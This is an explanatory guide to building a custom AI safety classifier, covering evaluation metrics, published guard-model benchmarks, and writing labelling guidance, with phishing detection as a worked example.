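# Building a custom text classifier for an AI safety category: definition, examples, labelling guidance, reviewer agreement and a first baseline of rules

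## What does a custom safety classifier do, and when is one worth building?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to a category, such as the spam filter in an email service. Safety classifiers detect harmful material, such as threats, encouragement of self-harm or help with fraud, and companies that run AI assistants use them to screen what users ask and what the assistant replies. Several developers publish ready-made safety classifiers, known as guard models or guardrails, which typically cover a broad range of harms. The builders of a custom safety classifier instead pick one kind of harm, write down what counts as an instance of it and what does not, and build a detector for it. The classifier is custom because they write their own definition, whether the detector is a list of phrases or a language model with billions of parameters.

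### From a text to a flag

Most classifiers give each text a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the text is more likely to belong to the category. The operator sets a threshold, and the program flags every text that scores above it. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, a guard model from the AI company Reflection. The model takes in a user's request, with or without the assistant's reply, and returns 14 scores, one for each category in Reflection's safety policy. By default it flags a text when any score reaches 0.5, which the paper calls only a starting point. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones, so choosing the threshold is a separate task. When a message is flagged, the operator may block it, warn the user, pass the conversation to a member of staff or simply record the flag.

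Operators run classifiers at several points. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, points out that blocking a prompt before the assistant starts work also saves the cost of an answer. But some harm appears only in the reply. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer, several paragraphs in, begins to explain how to make a poison. Their own guard, from the vendor Astroware AI, scores a reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the assistant can stop mid-answer.

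A company can also run a classifier over stored logs to find misuse that nobody stopped at the time. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an account of how OpenAI built its moderation model, describes two more uses. A classifier can help evaluate a language model by counting how often it produces harmful text, and it can filter the data on which developers train models. The consequences of a mistake depend on the use. A wrong flag on a live prompt refuses help to someone who did nothing wrong, while in a log review it takes a staff member a minute or two to check, and in a training set it removes one document among billions.

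### The phishing example

A hypothetical AI assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day. In 200 of them, the user seeks help with phishing or the assistant gives it. Phishing means sending messages that appear to come from a trusted sender in order to obtain passwords or money. The 200 conversations are the positives, and the other 99,800 are the negatives. Some negatives look much like positives, such as when an employee asks how to report a suspicious email or a trainer wants a list of warning signs for a staff course. These are called hard negatives, and a good classifier should not flag them.

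The prevalence is the share of positives, here 0.2%. Real harms can be rarer. In a sample of user prompts to OpenAI's models, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful content with threats in 0.017%.

Suppose a phishing detector catches 90% of the positives and wrongly flags 1% of the negatives. One day's traffic then divides as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
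| Phishing | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Not phishing | 998 (false positives) | 98,802 (true negatives) | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,178 | 98,822 | 100,000 |

All the usual measures come out of these four cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of positives that the detector flags | 180 / 200 | 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of negatives that the detector flags | 998 / 99,800 | 1% |
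| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are positive | 180 / 1,178 | 15.3% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 180 / (2 × 180 + 998 + 20) | 0.26 |

The precision surprises most people who meet it for the first time. A detector that is right about 90% of the positives and 99% of the negatives produces a pile of flags in which about 85% are wrong. The reason is the base rate. There are 499 negatives for every positive, so even 1% of the negatives is a far larger number than 90% of the positives. In general:

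precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With the example's figures, this is 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.00998), or about 0.15. The problem doesn't show up in plain accuracy, the share of all texts that the detector gets right, which is 99.0% here. A program that never flagged anything would score 99.8%.

The formula also explains why a test on a balanced sample can mislead. On 1,000 phishing conversations and 1,000 harmless ones, the same detector makes 900 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, which raises its precision to 98.9% and its F1 to 0.94. One remedy is to measure recall and the false positive rate on the test set, then compute precision for a realistic prevalence. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, does this for prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. The phishing detector's precision at those levels would be 48%, 83%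 and 91%, all well above the 15% that its operator would see in practice.

Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on the use. If staff check flags in the logs at two minutes each, the 1,178 daily flags take about 39 hours of work, which a team of five could manage. If the detector blocked conversations automatically, it would block 998 legitimate ones a day. To raise precision to 50% without losing recall, the builders would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.18%, and to reach 90% they would have to cut it to 0.02%.

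Rates in that region are attainable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. In a month's trial on production traffic from December 2025, the defence flagged 0.05% of queries, against 0.38% for an earlier system. Even if every flag had been wrong, its false positive rate would have been about 0.05%. The flag rate alone isn't enough to calculate precision, because nobody knows how many of the queries were real attacks.

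Each of these measures describes one threshold. To compare detectors across all thresholds, researchers plot precision against recall as they lower the threshold, then calculate the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect detector scores 1, while one that assigns random scores gets an AUPRC of roughly the prevalence, which is 0.002 on the assistant's traffic and 0.5 on a balanced sample. Two AUPRC values are therefore comparable only when they come from the same data.

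### When an existing classifier will do

A team that wants to detect phishing should first look at existing tools, and compare their categories before their scores. Reflection's guard has no phishing category. The nearest, fraud and deception, covers deception for financial or material gain, including scam scripts, forged documents, impersonation and social engineering. That category includes much besides phishing, and it may miss phishing done for other reasons, such as spite or espionage. A sample policy that Google offers developers puts phishing scams under "malicious content", along with spam and jailbreaking methods. Someone would still have to separate the phishing from everything else flagged under either category.

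Differences in definition seem to affect how well a classifier performs. In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI compared their moderation model with Perspective API, a comment-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). On test data that followed OpenAI's definitions, OpenAI's model led by 0.80 to 0.69 on hateful content and by 0.74 to 0.52 on violence. On Jigsaw's data, Perspective led by 0.88 to 0.85 on insults and by 0.75 to 0.61 on threats, though OpenAI's model stayed slightly ahead on identity hate.

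Different definitions are a more likely cause of these results than training on similar text, because OpenAI's model was trained on half of Jigsaw's training data and still lost most of the Jigsaw comparisons. But some of Jigsaw's categories, including threats, had no exact counterpart in OpenAI's, so OpenAI used approximate matches. Its model also beat Perspective at detecting hate in two outside datasets, so a model can do well even when its definitions differ from the dataset's.

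According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, and will not provide direct support for migration. Anyone who relies on Perspective will have to find a replacement and reset every threshold. A team with its own definition and labelled examples can at least test the replacement quickly.

A classifier built for one category can also fail completely on another. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested Granite Guardian HAP, a small toxicity classifier from IBM, on answers to biology questions. The test material included 47 groups of prompts that kept the topic the same but varied the risk from benign to dual-use (useful for both research and misuse). Benign and dual-use flag rates could be compared for two assistants, Gemini 3.5 Flash and o4-mini, and the classifier flagged none of either assistant's answers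 in either group. At the same thresholds, however, it flagged 4.4% and 7.7% of a separate set of legitimate biology questions.

A detector of abusive language may well have nothing to go on in a politely worded laboratory protocol, but the experiment cannot establish this. The classifier accepts only 512 tokens, and most of the texts were cut off at that limit (134 of 141 for Gemini and 105 of 141 for o4-mini), so the dangerous details may have been in the missing part. The dual-use and benign items were separable, since a Claude model told to intervene only against operational help flagged dual-use items more often than benign ones, by 60 percentage points on Gemini's answers and 28 on o4-mini's.

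### What public benchmarks say about current guards

Guard models have improved a great deal since 2022, but almost all of the many comparisons between them come from companies with something to sell. Artificial Analysis, for example, compared guard models "in partnership with NVIDIA", which makes several of the models tested, though the firm says it did the analysis independently. It ran each model on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets and concluded that no single guard is best, because the right choice depends on how much a miss and a false flag would each harm the product.

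Two papers from rival developers put Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, far ahead of Meta's Llama Guard 4. *RealGuard* (2026), which presents a guard of its own, gives F1 scores, as percentages, on five public sets of assistant replies. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B averages 81 in its stricter setting, and Llama Guard 4 averages 64. *Exstill* (2026), whose developers also have a competing guard, covers 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B comes first there, the developers' own guard is within a point of it, and Llama Guard 4 trails that guard by 13 to 15 points in English. Neither team had a reason to flatter Qwen3Guard, so the gap is more believable than a maker's praise of its own product. Lenin and colleagues report 83.6 for their much smaller guard, averaged over six sets of English replies.

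An average score can hide large differences between test sets. In the *RealGuard* figures, Llama Guard 4 scores 89 on replies to XSTest, a set built around harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and 44 on another set, SafeRLHF. Part of such a gap comes from the labels. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that datasets and guard models often define their categories in incompatible ways, which makes category-by-category comparison unreliable. To estimate roughly how large the problem is, Ovalle and colleagues had two language models compare the labels in public benchmarks with Reflection's policy, then removed the 16% of requests on which both models found a conflict. Of the 891 requests removed, 792 were labelled "harmful". Average F1 on requests changed as follows.

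| Model | F1 with original labels | F1 after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 0.816 | 0.941 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.779 | 0.942 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.770 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.767 | 0.935 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 0.819 | 0.874 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 0.690 | 0.862 |

The top four models end up within one point of each other, while changing the labels moved each one's score by 12 to 17 points, so for these models the choice of definition mattered more than the choice of model. The exact size of the effect is somewhat doubtful because GLM and DeepSeek did the filtering, which removed errors the two had in common. Ovalle and colleagues also note that many models now exceed 95% on several of the public sets, which leaves little room to tell strong guards apart.

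F1 is also a poor guide to the burden of false flags. On Reflection's own test, the strict setting of Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B has a better F1 on requests than the loose setting (78% against 64%), but it flags 29% of safe requests against 6%. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed Reflection's guard to flag 5% of safe requests, it caught 77 of 88 requests for help with fraud. At those rates, the invented assistant's traffic would produce about 175 true flags and 4,990 false ones a day, a precision of 3%. The rate of false flags should be lower on ordinary traffic, because the test deliberately includes harmless requests that fall in a gray area. The operator would need a sample of its own conversations to measure how much lower.

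### Deciding whether to build

The sensible first step is to run one or two existing guards on a few hundred of the operator's own conversations, including known phishing attempts and plenty of hard negatives. If a guard catches enough and the false flags are tolerable, there is no need to build a custom classifier. One is worth building when the guards' categories don't match the one the operator needs, or when the text is of a kind the guards can't handle. Reflection's guard, for instance, is meant for English conversation, and its makers did not test it on other languages or on transcripts in which an AI agent uses tools.

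The two can also work together, with a broad guard passing suspicious conversations to a narrow classifier. Anthropic's system has this two-stage form, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the first stage passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The second stage can't catch anything the first one missed. If a general guard passes on 87.5% of the phishing and the custom classifier catches 90% of that, the pair catches 79%.

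Even deciding not to build a custom classifier for phishing requires a definition of phishing and a set of conversations that people have labelled according to it. Without both, nobody can tell whether an existing guard finds phishing well enough. A custom classifier needs the same two things first, so the work is useful whatever the decision.

The builders start by defining the category. They then collect positive, negative and adversarial examples, write guidance for the reviewers who will label them, and measure how closely the reviewers agree. Where reviewers disagree, the builders fix the guidance or the definition and settle the disputed labels. Next, they write simple rules as a baseline. They adopt a language model or a trained classifier only if it beats the rules by enough to justify its cost. Finally, they test whichever method they choose on conversations they didn't use to build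 it.

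## How do you write a definition and labelling guidance that different people apply the same way?

Once the builders have a definition, reviewers need labelling guidance, a longer document that explains how to apply the definition to particular cases. The builders use the reviewers' labels to develop detectors and to score them, so inconsistent labels make both the detectors and their scores less reliable.

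Scams are hard to label consistently. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), reviewers marked which tweets were scams and which contained adult content. Raw agreement exceeded 97% on both, but high raw agreement is easy to reach when very few tweets fall into either category. The study also reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among a group of reviewers after discounting the agreement expected by chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance). Across languages, kappa averaged 0.71 for adult content and only 0.25 for scams. Rare labels lower kappa, but the study also describes scams as harder to label consistently.

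### Whose judgement should a label record?

Before writing guidance, the builders have to decide whether they want the reviewers' own opinions or a written rule applied consistently. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these approaches descriptive and prescriptive. Descriptive guidance asks each reviewer for a personal judgement, so the labels are a survey of the reviewers' opinions. Prescriptive guidance asks reviewers to set aside their own views and apply the rule as written.

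They tested the difference on hate speech. They took 200 Twitter posts from an existing dataset on which three earlier reviewers had split two to one. The majority had labelled 100 of them hateful and the other 100 not hateful. Sixty people in the UK, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, then labelled all 200 posts in the same order. Three groups of 20, each half men and half women, got different instructions.

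| Group | Question | Supporting text | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Under the control group's definition, a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, or targets people for belonging to one. Many teams would start with a definition about this short, but here it did not measurably improve agreement. The control group also disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group, so people given a one-sentence definition seem to have fallen back on their own opinions.

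This was one experiment on one category, and it can't show which part of the detailed guidelines made the difference. All the posts were contested, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably start higher. A kappa of 0.78 shows that people could apply the guidelines consistently, but it doesn't prove that the guidelines drew the line in the right place.

A detector that enforces an operator's policy needs prescriptive guidance. Röttger and colleagues give social media companies as their example, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also chooses prescriptive guidance for content moderation. When reviewers disagree under prescriptive guidance, either someone misapplied a rule or the rule has a gap, and the builders can fix both. Descriptive guidance makes it hard to tell a mistake from a sincere difference of opinion.

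Descriptive guidance is right for studying reviewers' opinions themselves. For example, earlier surveys cited by Röttger and colleagues found that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate random comments as toxic. A representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of reviewers per text. A phishing team might use this approach on a small scale to learn whether ordinary customers find a pushy marketing email deceptive, but it shouldn't label its test set that way.

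Some datasets fall between the two approaches by accident. Of the 11 abusive-language datasets that Röttger and colleagues examined, two fitted neither approach clearly. One of these had 11 detailed criteria, but they included whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag, which reviewers have to judge by personal opinion.

Prescriptive guidance is political because somebody has to choose the rule and may overlook the people it affects. Phishing is less contested than hate speech, but a team would still benefit from showing its draft to people who run security exercises and people who help fraud victims.

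### What the definition has to settle

The phishing example has so far used a one-sentence definition: messages that appear to come from a trusted sender and are sent to obtain passwords or money. That is no more than the control group had. The definition also doesn't specify whether reviewers are labelling a single message, a reply or a whole conversation.

Version 1.0 of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, covers only single exchanges of one prompt and one response, so it leaves out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions. That would be a serious gap for phishing. A user may ask for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, then ask to replace the company name with that of the customer's usual supplier, then supply a new bank account number. Each message seems harmless on its own. The invented assistant's builders therefore label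 whole conversations. Reviewers also note the first message at which the conversation meets the definition, because the overall label doesn't show where the problem began, and that matters for a detector that has to stop a reply midway.

Reviewers also need to know which surrounding text they may consider when they label a message. The policy behind Google's guard model *ShieldGemma* (2024) covers prompts that contain harmful content or try to elicit it. For replies, it covers only what the assistant generates and treats the prompt as context. Under a rule like this, reviewers would label a harmless reply to a harmful request as harmless.

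#### Asking for harm and containing harm

If there is only one phishing label, reviewers must decide for themselves whether it covers messages that contain phishing, messages that ask for it, or both, and they won't all decide the same way. For example, a victim might paste a phishing message into the chat to ask whether it is genuine, while someone else might ask for a fake bank notice without including any phishing text.

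OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, a developer of open-source safety tools, includes a sample spam policy with two labels. "Depiction" applies when the text contains spam, and "Request" applies when the user asks for spam to be made. An advertisement for a shopping site gets a spam level under Depiction only, while a request for a bulk sales message with ten links gets one under Request only. But another example, a question about how to make a link look legitimate so that people will enter their credentials, gets the highest level under both labels, even though it contains no phishing message. A reviewer who learned from that example would start marking requests as depictions.

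*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) separates three properties: offensive wording, the author's harmful intent, and usable instructions in the text. A person who asks how to commit murder and get away with it shows harmful intent, but the question contains no usable instructions. Five reviewers with a research background in language processing labelled 200 texts as safe, unsafe or uncertain on each property. On average, two reviewers agreed 70% of the time about wording, 71% about intent and 83% about instructions.

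The sample was chosen to include many texts on which the criteria conflict, so agreement may well be higher on ordinary texts. If few of the texts contained instructions, that could partly explain why reviewers agreed more about instructions. Still, people plausibly agree more readily about what a text would enable than about what its author was thinking. A definition of phishing can therefore be based on what a message would do to the person who received it.

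#### Elements that must all be present

The builders can split the one-sentence definition into three elements: (1) someone seeks or gives help with a message or web page, (2) the message or page falsely appears to come from a person or organisation the recipient already trusts, and (3) it would get the recipient to hand over passwords or money. Each element keeps something out of the category. Without the impersonation, the category would include help with an honest letter from a debt collector. Without the passwords or money, it would include help with a parody account. If help were not required, every victim who pasted in a suspicious message would count. The word "already" excludes most romance scams, because the criminal builds trust from nothing. A team that wants to include those scams would need to delete the word.

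The verbs in a definition need the same care. The summary of AILuminate's hazards published by the AI Alliance defines violent crimes as responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. A reply that praised phishing without explaining it would be a positive under that wording but a negative under a definition limited to help.

Some evidence suggests that explicit conditions help reviewers agree. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated part. Reviewers' agreement on a two-way label started close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.018. Agreement improved when the guidelines added a rule about breaking the text into propositions. It improved more sharply once they also required the unstated content to concern immigration or COVID-19, and reached 0.454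 in the third set. The new rules can't explain all of the improvement, because the reviewers had also had more practice by then and the texts were different.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.17 between a non-expert reader and a professional labelling team. The plan for the next version is therefore to use fewer labels, phrase the criteria as conditions a reader can check, and require a measured level of human agreement before scoring any judge against the labels.

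#### Exclusions and severity levels

News reports, lessons, novels and court documents contain harmful material for good reasons. Google advises developers to consider exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic content, and to illustrate each exception with examples. In OpenAI's 2022 moderation taxonomy, as Markov and colleagues describe it, three of the five categories have numbered subcategories, and those marked zero are for content that touches on the subject but is not undesired.

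| Category | Undesired | Not undesired |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | S3: involves minors. S2: shows acts that could be illegal in real life. S1: erotic, with nothing illegal | S0: not erotic, or in a context such as medicine or sex education |
| Hateful content | H2: threatens or calls for violence. H1: derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | H0.a: neutral mention of a group's identity. H0.b: hateful speech in context, such as a quotation with commentary |
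| Violence | V2: extremely graphic. V1: threats or support for violence | V0: neutral depiction of violence in context |

A reviewer with only the labels "hateful" and "not hateful" might hesitate over an article that quotes a racist speech to condemn it, because the speech itself is hateful. H0.b is a separate label for such articles. The zero levels also identify hard negatives, with almost no extra work for the builders.

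According to Markov and colleagues, subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement, though they give no figures. Their taxonomy still leaves some cases unsettled. It counts "I will kill you" as violence, but they accept that the same words may be unobjectionable in fiction. Whether violent content is acceptable also depends on the product. In Google's example, an application that suggests family activities might prohibit it, while one that summarises science fiction ideas might allow it.

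The upper levels separate harms that call for different treatment. A call to kill the members of a group can have very different consequences from a statement that they are dishonest, and a single "hateful" label would not distinguish the two. OpenAI trained its model to predict the five main categories and, separately, the most severe subcategories (S3, H2 and V2).

Middle levels are harder to define, because people use them for different purposes. H1 means a less severe harm. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the middle label "controversial" means the answer may depend on context or on the operator's policy. An operator can treat it as unsafe in a strict mode or as safe in a loose one. The Qwen team found these cases by training pairs of models, one strict and one lenient, and marking the texts on which they disagreed. OpenAI's sample spam policy mixes severity with certainty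 on one scale. Level 2 is "medium confidence", level 3 is "strong confidence" and level 4 is "maximum severity". Under this policy, the model should go down a level when a case is unclear, so a probable phishing message could end up on the same level as a definite chain of repetitive posts.

It is better to record severity and doubt separately. *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme close to this for classifiers of polarising and hateful posts in Kenya and Sudan. Reviewers labelled each post as not, potentially or definitely in the category, ticked features such as vilification or dehumanisation, and could use a separate field to flag a post for review if the definition was ambiguous.

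#### Neighbouring categories and the action that follows

Markov and colleagues tried to make OpenAI's categories as mutually exclusive as possible. Overlap is less of a problem for a custom classifier, which has only one category to assign, but reviewers may still reject a text because it seems to belong to another category. For example, a fake bank page that also installs malware is both phishing and malware. The definition should say that a text that meets all three elements is positive even if it also fits another category. When an operator runs several policies together, OpenAI recommends stating which one takes priority.

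Reviewers should also know what happens when the classifier flags a text, because people draw the line differently for deletion than for a second look. Some teams use the action as the label. Vys' *[What It Takes] To Write LLM-Friendly Content Moderation Policy* describes a policy on teenage self-harm that a child-safety group developed with Zentropi, a maker of content classifiers. The policy has four zones: remove, keep with a warning but exclude from searches and recommendations, exclude from both without a warning, and allow. One version covers ages 13 to 15 and another covers ages 13 to 17. Posts that express active suicidal thoughts are removed under the first version but stay up with a warning and limited visibility under the second. The team therefore had to label more than 1,100 items against both versions.

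In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two reviewers chose between allowing, warning, reviewing and refusing. They agreed on 23,787 of 27,819 first labels, or 85.5%. Only 518 of the 4,032 disagreements were between the two middle actions, "warn" and "review". In all the others, at least one reviewer chose to allow or refuse. Reviewers had more trouble deciding whether a case called for a middle action than choosing between the two.

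Labelling each conversation with the action to take keeps reviewers focused on the purpose of the labels, but it ties every label to one product's current rules. For phishing, it seems wiser to label what the user sought and what the assistant gave, and to keep a separate rule for what happens at each level. The operator can then change that rule without having the conversations relabelled.

### What goes into the guidance

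OpenAI recommends that a written policy for a language model have four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six short examples near the boundary. Human reviewers need the same four parts. It also helps them if the criteria are written as questions in a fixed order, where each answer either decides the label or leads to the next question. Two reviewers who work through the same questions are more likely to notice the same facts, and when they disagree, the builders can see which question they answered differently.

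Such questions can lead to more violations being recorded than if people judged directly whether an item breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four invented codes that each prohibited three features: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in flats, and guidelines for online comments. Each code had 2,000 items. For each item, 20 people saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Another 20 didn't see the rule and said only whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. The people who judged features produced more violations under all four codes.

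The difference was less than 8 percentage points for comments and clothing, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Only 3.5% of the comments drew significantly different answers, compared with 37.8% of the meals, so the effect may be modest for text. Even so, detectors trained on the feature answers found too many violations in all four settings. Telling people the general purpose of the task didn't remove the difference either. Phishing guidance should therefore keep the definition next to the questions and ask reviewers to check their final label against it. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for the answers about features, which are not the personal opinions that the word covers in the hate speech experiment.)

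No set of questions will settle every case, so the guidance also needs rulings on borderline ones. Each ruling should give its reason so that reviewers can apply it to new cases. For example, a reviewer who knows why security-training emails are positive can make a good guess about a training phone script, which the ruling alone doesn't cover. Examples work best in pairs that differ in one detail, so the reader can see what changes the label. OpenAI also advises against words like "generally" and "usually", because they leave the reader to decide when an exception applies.

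The written guidance must include a default for doubtful cases, and teams choose different ones. When the reviewers in Kenya and Sudan were evenly split, Cheboi and colleagues used the lower label so that their totals would be a lower bound on the amount of hateful or polarising material. For younger teenagers, Vys accepted more wrongful removals because it considered a miss worse. Either default can be reasonable. Missing context should have its own instruction, because a reviewer who can't see an attachment is in a different position from one who has read everything and still can't decide.

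Lastly, the document needs a version number and a record of changes, because language can shift while a project is under way. By the time of the Sudanese project, an Arabic expression that means "the wonderful ones" had come to be used as ethnic hate speech, and reviewers following an outdated guide would have let it through. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that reviewers don't normally record which guideline they relied on, so the link between guideline and label is lost. If they record the version and the ruling behind each label, the builders can recheck the affected conversations first when a ruling changes. At OpenAI, many revisions came from regular calibration sessions on disputed cases.

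### A page of guidance for phishing

The invented assistant's builders might write the following page. The numbered questions are its main part, and a reviewer stops at the first one that determines the label.

> **Phishing labelling guidance, version 1.2**
>
> **Definition.** A conversation is positive if the user seeks, or the assistant gives, help with a message or web page that poses as a person or organisation the recipient already trusts and would get the recipient to hand over passwords or money. Passwords include one-time codes, and money includes card details.
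>
> **Labels.** Read the whole conversation. Mark "Request" if the user seeks such help and "Reply" if the assistant gives it. Note the first message at which the conversation meets the definition.
>
> 1. Does the user seek, or the assistant give, help with making, improving, sending or hosting a message or web page? If not, mark the conversation negative.
> 2. Would it pose as someone the recipient already trusts? If not, mark the conversation negative.
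> 3. Would it get the recipient to hand over passwords or money? If not, mark the conversation negative.
> 4. Does the conversation only describe phishing, as in news, teaching or fiction, and contain nothing that anyone could send or put online? If so, mark it negative. Otherwise, mark it positive.
>
> **Level.** Mark level 2 if the assistant supplies something usable as it stands, and level 1 for all other positives, including requests it refuses. Staff check level 2 the same day and level 1 within a week.
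>
> **Ruling A, staff exercises.** A ready-to-send message is positive even if the user says that an employer approved it. Reviewers can't check the claim, and the message would work equally well in a real attack.
>
> **Ruling B, pasted messages.** Text that the user pastes in counts only if the user wants to send, copy or improve it, because otherwise the detector would flag victims.
>
> **Ruling C, fiction.** A complete message inside a story is positive, because a reader could copy it out.
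>
> **Example pair.** A user pastes in a message that claims to come from a bank. The conversation is negative if the user asks whether the message is genuine, and positive if the user asks for a more official tone.
>
> **If unsure.** Don't guess. Mark "unclear" and give the number of the question you couldn't answer. If text that you can't see might change the label, mark "missing context". Before moving on, reread the definition, and if your label seems wrong under it, mark the case for review.
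>
> **Changes.** Version 1.1 added one-time codes. Version 1.2 added ruling A, after reviewers split on staff exercises.

Here is how the page deals with five conversations.

| Conversation | How the guidance applies | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An IT manager says that her company has approved a security-training exercise. She asks for a fake payroll notice to send to staff, and the assistant writes it. | Passes questions 1 to 3. The notice is ready to send, so question 4 doesn't exclude it. Ruling A covers the claim of approval. | Positive: Request and Reply, level 2 |
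| A victim pastes in a message received from "the bank" and asks whether it is real. The assistant lists the warning signs. | Stops at question 1: nobody seeks or gives help with making or sending anything. Ruling B confirms this. | Negative |
| A user asks for an invoice reminder, then wants it to appear to come from the customer's usual supplier, with a new account number. The assistant refuses. | The first message alone would stop at question 2. The later ones add the impersonation and the diverted payment. | Positive: Request only, level 1 |
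| A novelist wants a scene in which a character falls for a fake email. The assistant describes the character's reaction but doesn't quote the email. | Reaches question 4, which excludes it because there is nothing to send. | Negative |
| A user pastes in an English message that asks for a bank password and wants it in Portuguese. There is no explanation. | The user may be a recipient who wants to understand it or a sender who wants to use it. | Unclear, question 1 |

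Sensible people are most likely to object to the ruling on the training exercise. Companies do run such exercises, and the manager is probably telling the truth. But anyone can type the same sentence, and the reviewer sees only the text. An operator that verifies its customers and sells to security firms could rule the other way. Making the ruling once matters most, because otherwise each reviewer would make their own. Ruling A is also easier to defend because a flag sends the conversation to a member of staff. If a flag blocked the user automatically, the builders might want to treat these exercises separately. A request for a list of warning signs to use in a staff course is labelled negative at question 1.

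The definition doesn't settle how to label the translation request. One possible rule is to label translations into the language the user writes in as negative, assuming the user is the reader, and translations out of it as positive. But that would wrongly flag someone helping a relative abroad understand a suspicious message. The builders might therefore prefer to leave such cases as unclear until they have seen a few dozen.

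### How long should the guidance be?

The phishing page is a little under 400 words, or roughly 500 tokens. OpenAI found in early testing that its safeguard model worked best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, though it could give reasonable results with about 10,000. It explains that a short policy lacks detail and a long one risks confusing the model, and says that writing for people is similar. These figures come from one family of models in 2025, so they are only a starting point for human reviewers.

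The hate speech experiment shows how much a very short text leaves open, but it compared a one-sentence definition with detailed guidelines and tested nothing in between. At the other extreme, Facebook's guidelines for content moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. As Röttger and colleagues point out, long and complex guidelines can require extra training, and reviewers need time to look things up and software that makes it easy. Reviewers are less likely to look things up when they are tired. One reviewer in the enthymeme study became less consistent towards the end of each set, which the study attributes to lapses of attention or mental overload.

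A sensible compromise is to keep one page on the reviewer's screen and put the rarer rulings in a separate, searchable casebook. Whether a ruling goes on the page should depend on how often it comes up. If a team has 2,000 conversations to label and a ruling applies to one in 1,000, putting it on the page helps with about two of them, while reviewers have to read past it on all the rest. The order of the questions also reduces reading, because most of the assistant's ordinary conversations have nothing to do with composing a message or building a web page, so the reviewer can stop at question 1.

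## Where do positive, negative and adversarial examples come from?

Positive examples are hard to find by choosing conversations at random. The invented assistant's builders would have to label about 25,000 conversations to find 50 cases of phishing. At 30 seconds each, that would take more than 200 hours, nearly all of it spent on recipes, homework and computer code. Self-harm was even rarer in OpenAI's 2022 sample of prompts, at 0.04%, so finding 50 examples would have taken about 125,000 labels.

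Builders therefore search for positives, generate them or write them by hand. Each method yields some kinds of phishing more readily than others, so it makes sense to combine several and record the source of every conversation. They also need harmless conversations that look like phishing, and adversarial examples, which are written or altered to make a detector misjudge them.

### Finding the first positives

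A random sample is still worth labelling, because no other source shows what ordinary traffic looks like. Only about four of 2,000 random conversations would be positive, but the rest would show which harmless requests the detector will process every day.

Searching for phrases is the quickest way to find more positives, but it can go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. A search for "phishing" mostly finds text from trainers, victims and journalists, because someone who wants a fake payroll notice doesn't need to use the word. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, give an example from news coverage of contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to search for, and articles that use the more precise-looking "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic views of the subject.

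Similarity search depends less on exact words. A program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The builders then retrieve the texts whose embeddings are closest to that of a known positive. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes a team that sorted attack prompts into categories and used this method when a category was too rare to turn up in a random sample. Similarity search finds new wordings of a familiar scam more easily than a scam that nobody on the team has thought of.

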